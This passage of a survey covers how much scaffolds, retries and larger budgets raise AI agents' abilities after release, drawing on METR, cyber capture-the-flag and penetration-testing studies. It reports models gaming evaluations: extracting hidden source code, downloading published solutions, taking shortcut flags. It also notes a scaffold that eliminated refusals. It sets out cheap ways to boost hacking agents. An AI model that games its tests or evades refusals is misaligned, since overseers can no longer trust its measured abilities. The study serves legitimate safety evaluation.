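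By October 2023 the totals were 16 for tools, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding, 161 for solution choice and 169 for data. To combine the five, Lifland and colleagues ranked them from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

total gain = 169 × 161^0.6 × 45^(0.6²) × 44^(0.6³) × 16^(0.6⁴)

This comes to about 45,000. The constant 0.6 was another guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The total would be about 1,200 with 0.3, the lowest value they considered defensible, and about 2.4 million with 0.8, the highest.

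Their main estimate was that the combined gain grew about tenfold a year, ranging from 4 to 40 times across those constants. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously and warned that the work contained "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work". Developers were spending more computation on enhancements over time, which inflated the trend, but the forecast also left out methods whose gains nobody could quantify. They expected these errors to roughly cancel out.

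There must also be a limit to how much enhancements can improve one model. Lifland and colleagues point out that no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which caps GPT-2's gain on that task below 10,000. Their formula gives a higher total. The cap applies to one old model and one task, but it suggests that the formula adds up more gains than any single model could achieve.

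For comparing risk domains, the larger drawback is that the "average task" hides the differences between them. The forecast's one speculation about these differences is that enhancements might greatly improve abilities that models lack, such as mathematics, advanced expertise and long-term planning, and add less to existing strengths such as coding and translation. If so, expert biology might gain more than the verifier argument implies. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the unit had serious flaws and recommended experiments that hold the model fixed and measure raw performance on benchmarks for each dangerous ability.

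### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 figures are best read as history, because developers now build many of the same enhancements into models before release.

The clearest update is Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), which estimates the gain from training models to reason at length by comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The gain was about 9 on difficult science questions and around 10 across several models and benchmarks, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. A comparison of two Claude models suggested that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Users can pay for longer thinking after release, but only the developer can do the training, so at most part of the gain is post-release.

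The gain was larger in mathematics than in creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this difference in part to how easily a program can check the answers. About 90% of the benchmarks examined showed some improvement, so tasks that are harder to check may still gain, but by less.

Few other estimates are available. Epoch AI's early 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists only three for improvements after initial training: the one from the 2023 study, the one for reasoning models, and a threefold yearly gain that Anthropic published without giving its reasoning. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Lifland repeats the tenfold estimate from the SaferAI forecast, advises taking it "very lightly" and reports finding no good data for agent benchmarks.

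*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to what is missing because it compares ways of running the same agent on AI research tasks. A scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 think more was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the model at its maximum reasoning setting, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped. It also cost 53% more to run. This efficiency ratio is related to the compute-equivalent gain but not identical to it.

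Gains can also be measured in calendar time, which allows a rough comparison of software and cyber tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) projected scores for agents with basic and with strong elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the projected date for reaching 90% was around March 2026 with strong elicitation and January 2028 with basic elicitation, a lead of 22 months. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the dates were December 2026 and June 2027, a lead of six months. The uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for the earlier Cybench date spans three years. The strong software results also came from a public leaderboard on which many groups had competed, so the longer lead may partly reflect how much work people had already put into software agents.

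## Scaffold experiments on autonomous tasks

The SaferAI forecast ended by recommending experiments that hold the model fixed. METR published one for autonomous tasks in the same month, March 2024. METR wanted to estimate how much a modest extra effort could improve the abilities of an already trained model, and so how large a safety margin testers should add.

### METR's 2024 experiment

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Some involved programming or server repair, and in one family the agent had to keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Only two tasks were hacking exercises and only one was a machine learning experiment. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weight.

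METR built four scaffolds of rising complexity:

1. The basic scaffold reads the model's text as commands and offers only a command line and Python.
2. The chat scaffold does the same through OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
3. The third scaffold adds tools for file editing, web browsing, images and structured reasoning, with adjusted prompts.
4. The fourth has the model propose eight actions at every step and carries out the one that a reward model rates highest. The reward model is a fine-tuned copy of the same model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

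Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had stopped rising. With the basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 model solved about 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, solved about 30%. METR's own work raised the June version's score from 30% to 38% (each ±6 points), but the rise was not statistically significant. The gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's most complex scaffold.

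OpenAI itself produced the 25-point gain, partly before it released GPT-4 and partly in a later version. Only METR's eight-point gain resembles what a user could add to a released model. A scaffold could also lower scores. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built with the LangChain library, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

METR said its estimates might be too high because it chose tasks it expected to suit these agents, and kept some task families only after an agent had solved at least one of their tasks. Both choices could exaggerate the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for raw GPT-4, so OpenAI's share may be smaller than it looks.

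The estimates might also have been too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI had perhaps trained less, leaving more room for improvement. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, without full access to the weights, and it skipped obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Its tasks also ruled out published methods such as LATS, which rely on several submissions with feedback on each. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about retries, which in theory should produce some of the largest gains.

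### Commercial scaffolds against simple loops

Anthropic and OpenAI now sell their own scaffolds for software work, Claude Code and Codex. METR measures most of its time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds, and sceptics suspected that these made the models look weaker than they were. In February 2026, METR compared the companies' scaffolds with its own.

METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Before each action in its other scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated one. Codex is close to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but its agent can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both commercial products use much longer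 prompts, which include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each company has optimised its product for its own models.

To see whether a difference might be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results at random and compared the time horizons each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that each product was compared with the stronger alternative for its model, since Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 better in Triframe than in ReAct.

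METR allowed 8 million tokens per task for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, and the products might have needed more. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still improving somewhat near its limit, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

METR's tests had other limitations. They used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better, though METR doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon. The integration of the products with METR's test system was also rough in places. Claude Code and Codex are mostly used with a person checking in, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Better prompts might prevent such mistakes,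 and METR thought small changes could bring moderate gains.

METR had already tested Claude Code and Codex when the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticised it for not doing so, and had earlier found no major improvement with several other models. METR now chooses a scaffold for each new model on a small development set and repairs spurious failures before running the full test, so its published time horizons already include some elicitation.

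### Separating scaffold effects from chance

A comparison of two scaffolds means little unless the tester knows how much the score varies when the same scaffold is run again. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this variation by running seven models in three scaffolds (also called harnesses) and repeating many of the runs unchanged. The scaffolds were Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

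Liu and Han compared scaffolds on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. A test on so few tasks would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on a larger set of 445. On that set, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within five points.

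Liu and Han also tested whether a year's work on a scaffold had helped. Claude Opus 5 solved almost the same number of the hardest tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one. The number also barely changed when they removed its command line or its file-editing tools, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out a small gain. They cite similar evidence from Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who found that 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain on a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use.

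Other studies also found that the choice of scaffold made little difference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) used long AI research tasks, which test abilities closer to those that cause concern. For each of three models, the best score in three runs differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. Average scores differed more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi-K2.7-Code, so the scaffold mainly affected how consistently the agent performed.

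Scaffolds affect cost more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task between combinations of scaffold and model, while the same model's success rate varied by at most eight percentage points across scaffolds. A cheaper scaffold could help an attacker who can check results and retry, because the same money buys more attempts. However, Liu and Han found no scaffold that was cheapest for every model.

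The spread in scores between scaffolds also seems to have narrowed over time. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected SWE-bench scores that span 20 points across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about four for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *Harness Engineering* (2026) offers an untested intuition about why. It suggests that an agent can do nothing without a loop and a tool, that the first few additions help a great deal, and that later ones mostly improve safety and convenience.

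### Tasks on which scaffolds still matter

Harder and less familiar tasks have produced much larger differences. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks. One benchmark consisted of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, each with an eight-hour limit. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of these tasks in the OpenHands scaffold but only 30% in the PI scaffold. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60% compared with 49% in OpenHands.

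Li and colleagues did not measure how much a rerun would change these scores, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap for Claude, which solved 36 tasks in one scaffold and 19 in the other. If a rerun changed 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's experiment, about eight tasks would be affected, and some of those changes would cancel out.

Many of the failures came from scaffolds that interfered with the model. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks hung on a command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was repeating the same faulty edit.

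A tester would probably start with the developer's own scaffold, so the more relevant comparison is between that scaffold and the best alternative. For Claude and GPT across the three benchmarks, the best alternative scored higher in four of six comparisons, by 2 to 8 points. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 4, where Claude scored 57% with OpenHands and 49% with Claude Code. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because picking the best of four scaffolds after seeing the scores favors those that scored well by chance.

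Starace found gaps of a similar size on GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file-reading questions. Starace compared ReAct with two scaffolds that separate planning from action. In "planner-actor-rater", one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts and a third reviews the work. In "planner-then-executor", the model writes a full plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt. Starace ran each of 139 questions up to three times per combination. The table shows the results in percentage points, excluding runs affected by the software fault.

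| Model | Best minus worst scaffold, easier questions | Best minus worst scaffold, harder questions | Planner-actor-rater minus ReAct, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

On the harder questions, all three Claude models gained clearly from the planner-actor-rater scaffold, and Opus's score rose from 56% to 84%. The gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Planner-then-executor was Gemini's best scaffold on the harder questions, at 86%, but Haiku's worst on the easier ones, at about 23%.

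Two features of the design probably inflate these gaps. ReAct had different tools, with a web browser in place of the search tool and no text editor, so comparisons with ReAct reflect differences in tools as well as in the loop. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus by almost the same amount. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, so scaffolds that make a model plan may add less in ordinary use.

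A scaffold can also help when a model has a small context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted an agent to a window of about 20,000 tokens. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck raised the number of programming tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. The gain matters for people who run open-weight models on modest hardware, but less for users of leading models, which have far larger windows.

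Optimisation tasks, in which an agent keeps improving one piece of work, provide the strongest case that current agents have unused ability. In a June 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn the preferences of a hidden judge. It wrote a prompt, a smaller Claude model used it to write poems, and the judge scored the poems. The agent could request a limited number of scores while it worked, and its result depended on the final prompt.

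Changes to the agent's instructions and scaffold roughly doubled its result at every budget. The new instructions advised it to keep trying different ideas and stated that near-perfect scores were possible. That statement alone raised GPT-5.5's result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale. The most effective scaffolds repeatedly cleared the agent's context. One stopped the agent whenever it submitted and started a fresh copy with a summary and all the files.

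Simply telling the agent to work harder was much less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs at a budget of 10,000 scores, the agent reported that it had run out of useful ideas, and on average it had used less than half of the budget. A more elaborate scaffold, in which a manager agent divided the budget among other agents, also did not help.

Better scaffolding explains only part of the doubling. The instructions told the agent how high a score it could reach, which a user with a new problem might not know. At a budget of 1,000 scores, the scaffolds that cleared the context also used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the new instructions alone, so part of the gain came from a larger inference budget. But a tester who used only the original setup would have missed about half of what the agent could achieve.

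### The dispute over unused ability

Researchers disagree about whether current models have much latent capability. Those who think they do argue that companies put more effort into building the next model than into exploring the last one. When OpenAI released GPT-3, for example, nobody knew about most of the abilities that people later found in it. A safety test would reveal all of a model's latent capability only if today's testers were as good at elicitation as engineers will be in several years.

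Sceptics reply that models' untapped capability has probably stopped growing since GPT-4, because developers now train models to do much of what once required prompts and scaffolds. If much capability remained untapped in coding, they argue, one of the many competing scaffolds should score well above the rest, yet competent scaffolds score about the same. They suggest testing whether any amount of elicitation could bring the best model of a year ago up to the level of today's best.

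The sceptics' argument is strongest for tasks that developers train on. Running a shop or using a website through its graphical interface is harder to score automatically, and developers have put much less work into training and scaffolding for such tasks. Agents' clumsy mistakes on these tasks may be fairly easy to fix. One suggested safeguard is to judge the danger as if better elicitation would let a model do messy tasks as well as the tasks it trained on. This gives only a rough limit, because nobody knows exactly how skill on one kind of task carries over to another. Some sceptics also find it plausible that more elicitation would make models much more helpful to someone developing biological weapons, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

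METR's measurements from late 2026 confirm that models are weaker on messy tasks but don't show why. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", a gain that came with a new model, not a new scaffold. Later that month it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may lack the necessary judgement, or testers may not yet have found the right way to elicit it. Running the same tasks in several scaffolds would help distinguish these explanations.

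Even on tasks with automatic scoring, the newest models' ability is now hard to measure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in METR's tests, for example by extracting hidden source code. Its time horizon in ReAct was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The scaffold can affect how often a model exploits a test, so a new scaffold might appear to increase ability when it has only increased cheating. Liu and Han had a similar problem in early runs with web access, where DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

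### How far autonomous tasks support the hypothesis

The evidence from autonomous tasks only weakly supports the hypothesis for scaffolds. On self-contained software tasks, replacing one competent scaffold with another should change a model's score by a few points, up or down. This fits the prediction that scaffolds add less to models already trained as agents. A model still needs a command line and a working loop, but testers already provide both, so these tools rarely produce a gain after release.

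The prediction that scaffolds help most on long tasks has mixed support. Differences between scaffolds were large on Terminal-Bench 4, which has an eight-hour limit, but small on the long AI research tasks and the hardest SWE-bench tasks. The large differences also came partly from pairing models with scaffolds that suited them poorly. Testers can find most of these poor pairings before release by trying several scaffolds, so they are more a failure of elicitation than a sign of later gains.

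None of these experiments directly compares autonomous work with the other risk domains. Li and colleagues provide one small comparison, from a benchmark of professional tasks done on a computer. When Kimi K3 moved from PI to a scaffold called openJiuwen, its score rose by about 25 points on 19 life-science tasks but fell by about two points on 18 tasks in computing and mathematics. Although the result covers only one model and a few tasks unrelated to weapons, it is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

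## Experiments that improve cyber agents on a small budget

METR's 2024 experiment on autonomous tasks left out repeated attempts, which in theory should help most where an agent can check its own success. Wei and colleagues used hacking exercises to test repeated attempts and four other ways to improve an agent. They wanted to know how much an attacker could improve an open-weight model with a few dollars' worth of computing and no outside help.

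### Five ways to improve the same agent

The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a programming model with about 32 billion weights. It ran in a basic scaffold for capture-the-flag exercises, with up to 20 turns per attempt. A turn was usually a command and its result.

Most of the experiment used InterCode CTF, a set of 100 exercises from a competition for high-school students. Ten didn't work, mostly because the servers they relied on had shut down. Wei and colleagues divided the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group. They also gave the agent more attempts and more turns on two harder sets, the 200 exercises of NYU CTF and the 40 of Cybench. In a single attempt, the agent solved 58% of the InterCode test exercises but about 6% of Cybench and 3% of NYU CTF.

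The budget was 8 GPU-hours, or eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36 to rent. The attacker has only the model and a signal when a flag is correct. Wei and colleagues ruled out help from stronger models and outside knowledge, because otherwise it would be unclear how much of the danger came from the model itself.

They tested five methods:

1. **More attempts.** The agent starts an exercise again from scratch until it finds the flag or reaches a limit.
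2. **More turns.** Each attempt can run for longer.
3. **Prompt revision.** After a failure, the same model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The next attempt's prompt includes the note.
4. **Self-training.** The agent tries the 54 development exercises once, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on its successful runs.
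5. **Workflow revision.** The model rewrites the part of the scaffold that controls each turn. The researchers score the new version on the development exercises, and the model uses the scores to write the next one.

Repeated attempts and prompt revision only work if the task can be reset. The other methods also work when the agent gets only one attempt, because they either improve the agent before the attack or let it spend longer on the attack.

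Wei and colleagues counted how many of the 36 test exercises the agent failed on average, which gives these success rates:

| Method | Attempts per exercise | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | 10 | 58.1% | 80.6% | 22.5 |
| Prompt revision | 10 | 55.0% | 81.4% | 26.4 |
| More turns (30 instead of 20) | 1 | 55.0% | 58.1% | 3.1 |
| Workflow revision (two rounds) | 1 | 55.0% | 63.3% | 8.3 |
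| Self-training (five passes over the data) | 1 | 55.0% | 53.3% | −1.7 |

The two starting figures, 55.0% and 58.1%, are both for the unimproved agent with one attempt and 20 turns, so a gain of three points could easily be chance.

Most of the benefit of retrying came early. The second attempt solved between three and four more exercises on average, and the tenth solved only 0.3 more. Wei and colleagues consider prompt revision the riskiest method within their budget, but from the second attempt to the tenth, its lead over plain retries was always less than one exercise out of 36. Prompt revision also uses more computation per attempt, so 8 GPU-hours allow at most 15 revised attempts per exercise, compared with 33 plain ones.

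The evidence on self-training is contradictory. The agent produced only 33 successful runs on the development exercises, and the researchers split these runs into 181 pairs of prompts and replies. According to their plots, a copy of the agent trained on these pairs for five passes beat the original on the test exercises at every number of attempts. But their failure counts show no improvement, with 16.2 failed exercises before training, 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. Self-training used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, and the gain was probably small at best.

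Self-training also made the agent's answers less varied. After ten passes, the copy did better on the development exercises with a single attempt but worse with many, because retrying helps only if the agent does something different. The number of exercises on which it repeated the same response until it ran out of turns rose from 0.9 to 1.8.

Fine-tuning can also make a model much worse at cyber tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen3.5 model. The original model solved 19.7% of NYU CTF, one version solved 23.4%, and the other solved only 4.8%.

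Workflow revision seems to have helped mainly by fixing a clumsy interface between the model and the scaffold. Before revision, the agent failed an average of 2.9 exercises because the scaffold couldn't parse its replies. After two rounds, these failures were gone, but more runs reached the turn limit. Seven more rounds brought no improvement. A model that already follows the scaffold's format would have less to gain.

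### The meaning of "more than 40%"

Wei and colleagues report that 8 GPU-hours can raise the agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to its baseline of 0.58. The improved rate is therefore above 0.81, a gain of at least 23 percentage points, or eight or nine more exercises solved out of 36. This result applies only to the InterCode test exercises.

The baseline allows one attempt per exercise, while the improved figure allows many. This comparison is reasonable for measuring what an attacker gains from being able to retry until one succeeds.

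It is less suitable as an estimate of post-release gain, because testers can retry too. If the baseline also allowed ten attempts, prompt revision would add less than one point. Some developers already report results for many attempts. Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI allowed 12 in its tests of o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic published Cybench results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1, 10 and 30. Much of the 40% would already appear in the release score of a model tested this way, but tests that allow only one attempt per exercise would miss that latent capability. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number of attempts and turns until scores stop improving.

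If the attacker has only one attempt, the largest measured gain is 8 points, or about 15% over the baseline, from revising the workflow. Extra turns added about three points, and Wei and colleagues saw no improvement beyond 40 turns. The agent often got stuck, and in one run with a 60-turn limit it began repeating itself on the fifth turn. The gain on one-attempt tasks was about a third of the gain on resettable ones, which fits the theory.

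Even the larger figure is uncertain. The confidence intervals account for random variation between runs but treat the 36 exercises as fixed, so they don't show how well the gain would carry over to other exercises. Retries also helped on Cybench and NYU CTF, but raising the number of turns from 10 to 30 added only about one point on each.

### Scaffolds built by specialists

In workflow revision, a fairly small model revised its own scaffold. Several teams of security researchers have built more ambitious scaffolds and compared them with simpler ones running the same model.

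Two of these scaffolds rely on delegation. In *D-CIPHER* (2025), one copy of the model plans and passes each step to another copy with an empty context. ARTEMIS, described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), also directs subagents, and it keeps notes and checks each finding before submitting it. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) instead ran one model in several existing scaffolds at once and let the agents share what they found.

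Other experiments gave the model better tools. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with an agent that had a plain command line and added 38 security tools with instructions, a planner that estimates how hard each approach will be, and a separate memory. In *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), the model chose among five high-level actions, which ready-made programs then carried out.

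| Study | Model | Test | Change | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D-CIPHER* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 NYU CTF exercises | Delegation | 13.0% | 19.0% | 6.0 |
| *D-CIPHER* | GPT-4o | 200 NYU CTF exercises | Delegation | 6.0% | 10.5% | 4.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 | Cybench | Delegation, notes and checks | 45.9% | 48.6% | 2.7 |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | alias2-mini | 33 Cybench exercises | Four scaffolds sharing findings, against the best single one | 45.5% | 57.6% | 12.1 |
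| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 104 web exercises | Tools, planner and memory | 54% | 85% | 31 |
| Singer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 simulated networks | High-level actions | 7.5% | 92.5% | 85 |

Percentage points are the safer measure here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's six-point gain is a 46% relative improvement, which sounds larger than Wei and colleagues' headline figure, but in points it is only about a quarter of their gain.

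Delegation added little on self-contained exercises. It does seem to explain the gain in *D-CIPHER*, because Claude's score fell to 14.0% when the researchers removed the planner. But when they instead removed the component that writes the planner's opening prompt, the score rose to 22.0%. A competing scaffold with interactive security tools added half a point for Claude and 3.5 points for GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues attribute their 2.7-point difference on Cybench to chance.

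The same choice of scaffold made much more difference on a real network. Lin and colleagues had ten security professionals and several agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. They scored each valid finding for difficulty and severity. GPT-5 scored 19.4 in the simple scaffold CyAgent, 38.6 in Codex and 53.2 in ARTEMIS, while the professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. Lin and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, but the results support the prediction that scaffolds matter most on long tasks.

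Part of the ARTEMIS gain came from a larger inference budget. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS worked throughout the ten hours that were evaluated. The scaffold also affected refusals. Claude Code refused the task when it ran Claude Sonnet 4, but a version of ARTEMIS that used the same model for its subagents had no refusals.

Deng and colleagues' results suggest that different additions help with short and long tasks. On the web exercises, most of which take one to three steps, the tools added 14 points, the planner 9 and the memory 8. On a simulated company network, the agent took over two of the five machines with or without the tools, and the planner and the memory each added one more. Five machines is a very small sample, but the pattern fits the failures that Deng and colleagues examined in older scaffolds. Those agents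 failed short tasks mostly because they lacked a tool or used it wrongly, and long tasks because they lost track of what they had found or spent too long on one approach.

The largest gain, from 3 to 37 of 40 networks, depends heavily on human expertise built into the software. When Singer and colleagues replaced the high-level actions with lower-level ones, none of ten models succeeded in any of the ten networks tested. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all five kinds of action itself, it failed in all three networks tested. The measure is also generous, since a network counts as a success if the agent obtained at least one valuable item in any of five trials. The agent obtained every valuable item in only nine networks.

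The toolkit still counts as a source of post-release gain, because its code is public and anyone can connect it to a released model. A successful attack took less than an hour and cost at most $15 in model fees. But the 85 points measure the model and the toolkit together, and Wei and colleagues banned outside help to avoid mixing the two. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledges that some of the tools were made with these test networks in mind and that real networks would require new ones.

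### Newer models and specialist scaffolds

As models improve, they need less of this help. In a later test, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a standard command line and common security tools on a simulation of the 2017 Equifax data breach. It succeeded in two of five trials, whereas Sonnet 3.5 had needed the toolkit. But Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks tested. *Cochise* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that minimal scaffolds are enough for leading models, while extra layers help smaller models attack networks of several machines.

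Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model because a leading one would solve the easier exercises in any scaffold, which would hide the differences between scaffolds. The model solved between 7 and 15 of the 33 exercises, depending on which of the five scaffolds it used. This range probably overstates how much the scaffold matters for the best models. Four agents working at once solved 19 exercises when they shared findings and 17 when they didn't, so some of the gain over a single agent comes from having four attempts.

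Deng and colleagues compared five older scaffolds. With GPT-4o, the scaffolds solved between 27% and 39% of the web exercises, and with GPT-5 between 40% and 49%. The researchers call this a large convergence because the gap between the best and worst scaffolds roughly halved relative to the lowest score, but it shrank only from 12 to 9 percentage points.

Their new scaffold then beat the best of four older ones by 24 points with GPT-5.2. This weakens the sceptics' argument that similar scores across competent scaffolds mean little ability remains untapped, because the existing scaffolds may all share the same weaknesses. The result still calls for caution, because Deng and colleagues were testing their own system, each older scaffold kept its original tools, and the 85% is the best of three trials (the average was 83%).

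A 24-point gain is larger than most differences between competent scaffolds on software tasks, which seems to support the hypothesis for cyber operations. But none of these studies involved equal effort on scaffolds for both domains. Many groups had already competed to improve software agents, so cyber scaffolds may have had more obvious faults left to fix.

### From exercises to real targets

Wei and colleagues' model was far behind the leading models of 2026, and even behind newer open-weight models of similar size. It solved about 3% of NYU CTF, compared with 19.7% for the Qwen3.5 model in *Feyospace-v1*, although the scaffolds differed. We can't assume that a newer model would also gain 23 points, because leading models already solve most short exercises. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the web exercises with Deng and colleagues' scaffold. Repeating the experiment with such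 models would require much harder tasks, on which retries might again add a lot, or might add almost nothing.

Capture-the-flag exercises also make retries look more useful than they would be against many real systems. Deng and colleagues point out that every exercise has a solution, usually with a single route to it, while a real system may have no usable weakness. If it has none, more attempts won't help. *AgentLSD* (2026) adds that flags are artificial and that the exercises are puzzles rather than working systems.

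More attempts also give an agent more chances to score without breaking in. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traces 1,400 attempts by six models and separates genuine solutions from shortcuts. In some recorded solutions, the flag in the agent's reasoning did not come from the target. Such shortcuts raise the measured gain but would be useless in a real attack.

The most important difference is that nobody tried to detect or block the agents in Wei and colleagues' exercises or in Singer and colleagues' networks. The university network had real security controls, but the IT department had agreed to the test and was monitoring it. None of these experiments measures how much retries help when a failed attempt can alert someone. The $36 result therefore applies best to tasks that attackers can reset and work on in private.

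## Experiments that raise only the computing budget

Wei and colleagues got their largest gain by letting a small model try again, which takes money but no technical skill. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, have since measured how much a larger computing budget improves some of the best models, and published the results in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

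### Ten to fifty times the usual budget

Until late 2025, the usual limits on tokens or turns made little difference to cyber tests, because models tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes long before reaching those limits. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular to 1,000 turns. Both tested models released before and during November 2025. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but by less.

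Most of those 50 million tokens are probably text the model has already seen, because it rereads its context at every turn and each reading counts towards the budget. At 100,000 tokens per turn, the budget lasts 500 turns. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

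A run this long can exceed the model's context window, so AISI used context compaction. When the record of the run approaches the limit, the model summarizes the earlier turns, and the scaffold replaces them with the summary. The agent loses some detail but can keep working. Because compaction is part of the scaffold, the experiment did not test budget alone. AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of scaffold and model, but older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that using a large budget well depends on the model.

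The success rates AISI measured rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase takes between four and five doublings, so each adds about five points. At the same rate, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens.

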